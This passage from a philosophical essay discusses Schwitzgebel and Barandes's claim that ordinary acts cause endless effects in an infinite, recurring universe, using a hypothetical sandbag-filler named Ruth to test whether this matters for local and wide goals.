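- The effects of ordinary acts continue forever and sometimes reach these galaxies.

A chain of effects could stop if something absorbed a particle without behaving any differently afterwards, or if a coincidence restored exactly what would have happened anyway. Schwitzgebel and Barandes reply that each disturbance affects many particles. If each disturbance causes $n$ more, there are $n^m$ after $m$ steps, and the effects continue even if a small proportion of the chains stop.

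Readers raised other objections to an earlier version, Schwitzgebel's *Almost Everything You Do Causes Almost Everything* (2021). One argued that the signal from your hand soon disappears among countless others, so it shouldn't be called a cause. Schwitzgebel answered that, whatever we call a cause, the scientist would have died if you hadn't raised your hand. This seems right, since an effect can be real even if nobody could trace it.

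Another reader pointed out that cosmic expansion might eventually leave every particle with nothing to disturb. Schwitzgebel replied that chance fluctuations would produce new things for the particles to hit. Boddy and colleagues would reject that reply, because they think such a universe may settle into a state without these fluctuations. The argument is therefore only as strong as the case that chance fluctuations would produce towns and brains.

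Even if it succeeds, it makes little difference to a local goal. Schwitzgebel and Barandes make an exception for things we pick out with words such as "I" and "this". You will cause *some* baseball to pass through *some* brick wall by a quantum fluke, but almost certainly not the ball in your hand through the wall in front of you. Similarly, Ruth's sandbags may save or flood endlessly many future Harwicks, but none of them is the town she is trying to save. An act that raises this planet's chance of survival by 0.4 is still worth 0.4 to someone with a local goal.

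Recurrence might seem to make more difference to a wide goal, because Ruth's acts would now cause some of her duplicates' acts. Schwitzgebel and Barandes call a future person your puppet if she does something because you acted with the intention that a future person would do it. If Ruth fills a sandbag intending that later Ruths will do the same, then some later Ruth who wouldn't otherwise have filled one will do so. A causal theorist therefore seems to have a way to influence the share of towns that survive.

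But Ruth's act will also cause other Ruths to leave their sandbags empty, and she can't know which effect will be more common. She can't steer her puppets either, because moving her arm slightly differently might affect different people, and her next movement might never affect the same person. Schwitzgebel and Barandes think that controlling someone through a series of acts might require a space that closes up on itself, where the effects of different acts keep meeting. As far as Ruth can predict, filling a sandbag doesn't change the share of future Harwicks that stay dry.
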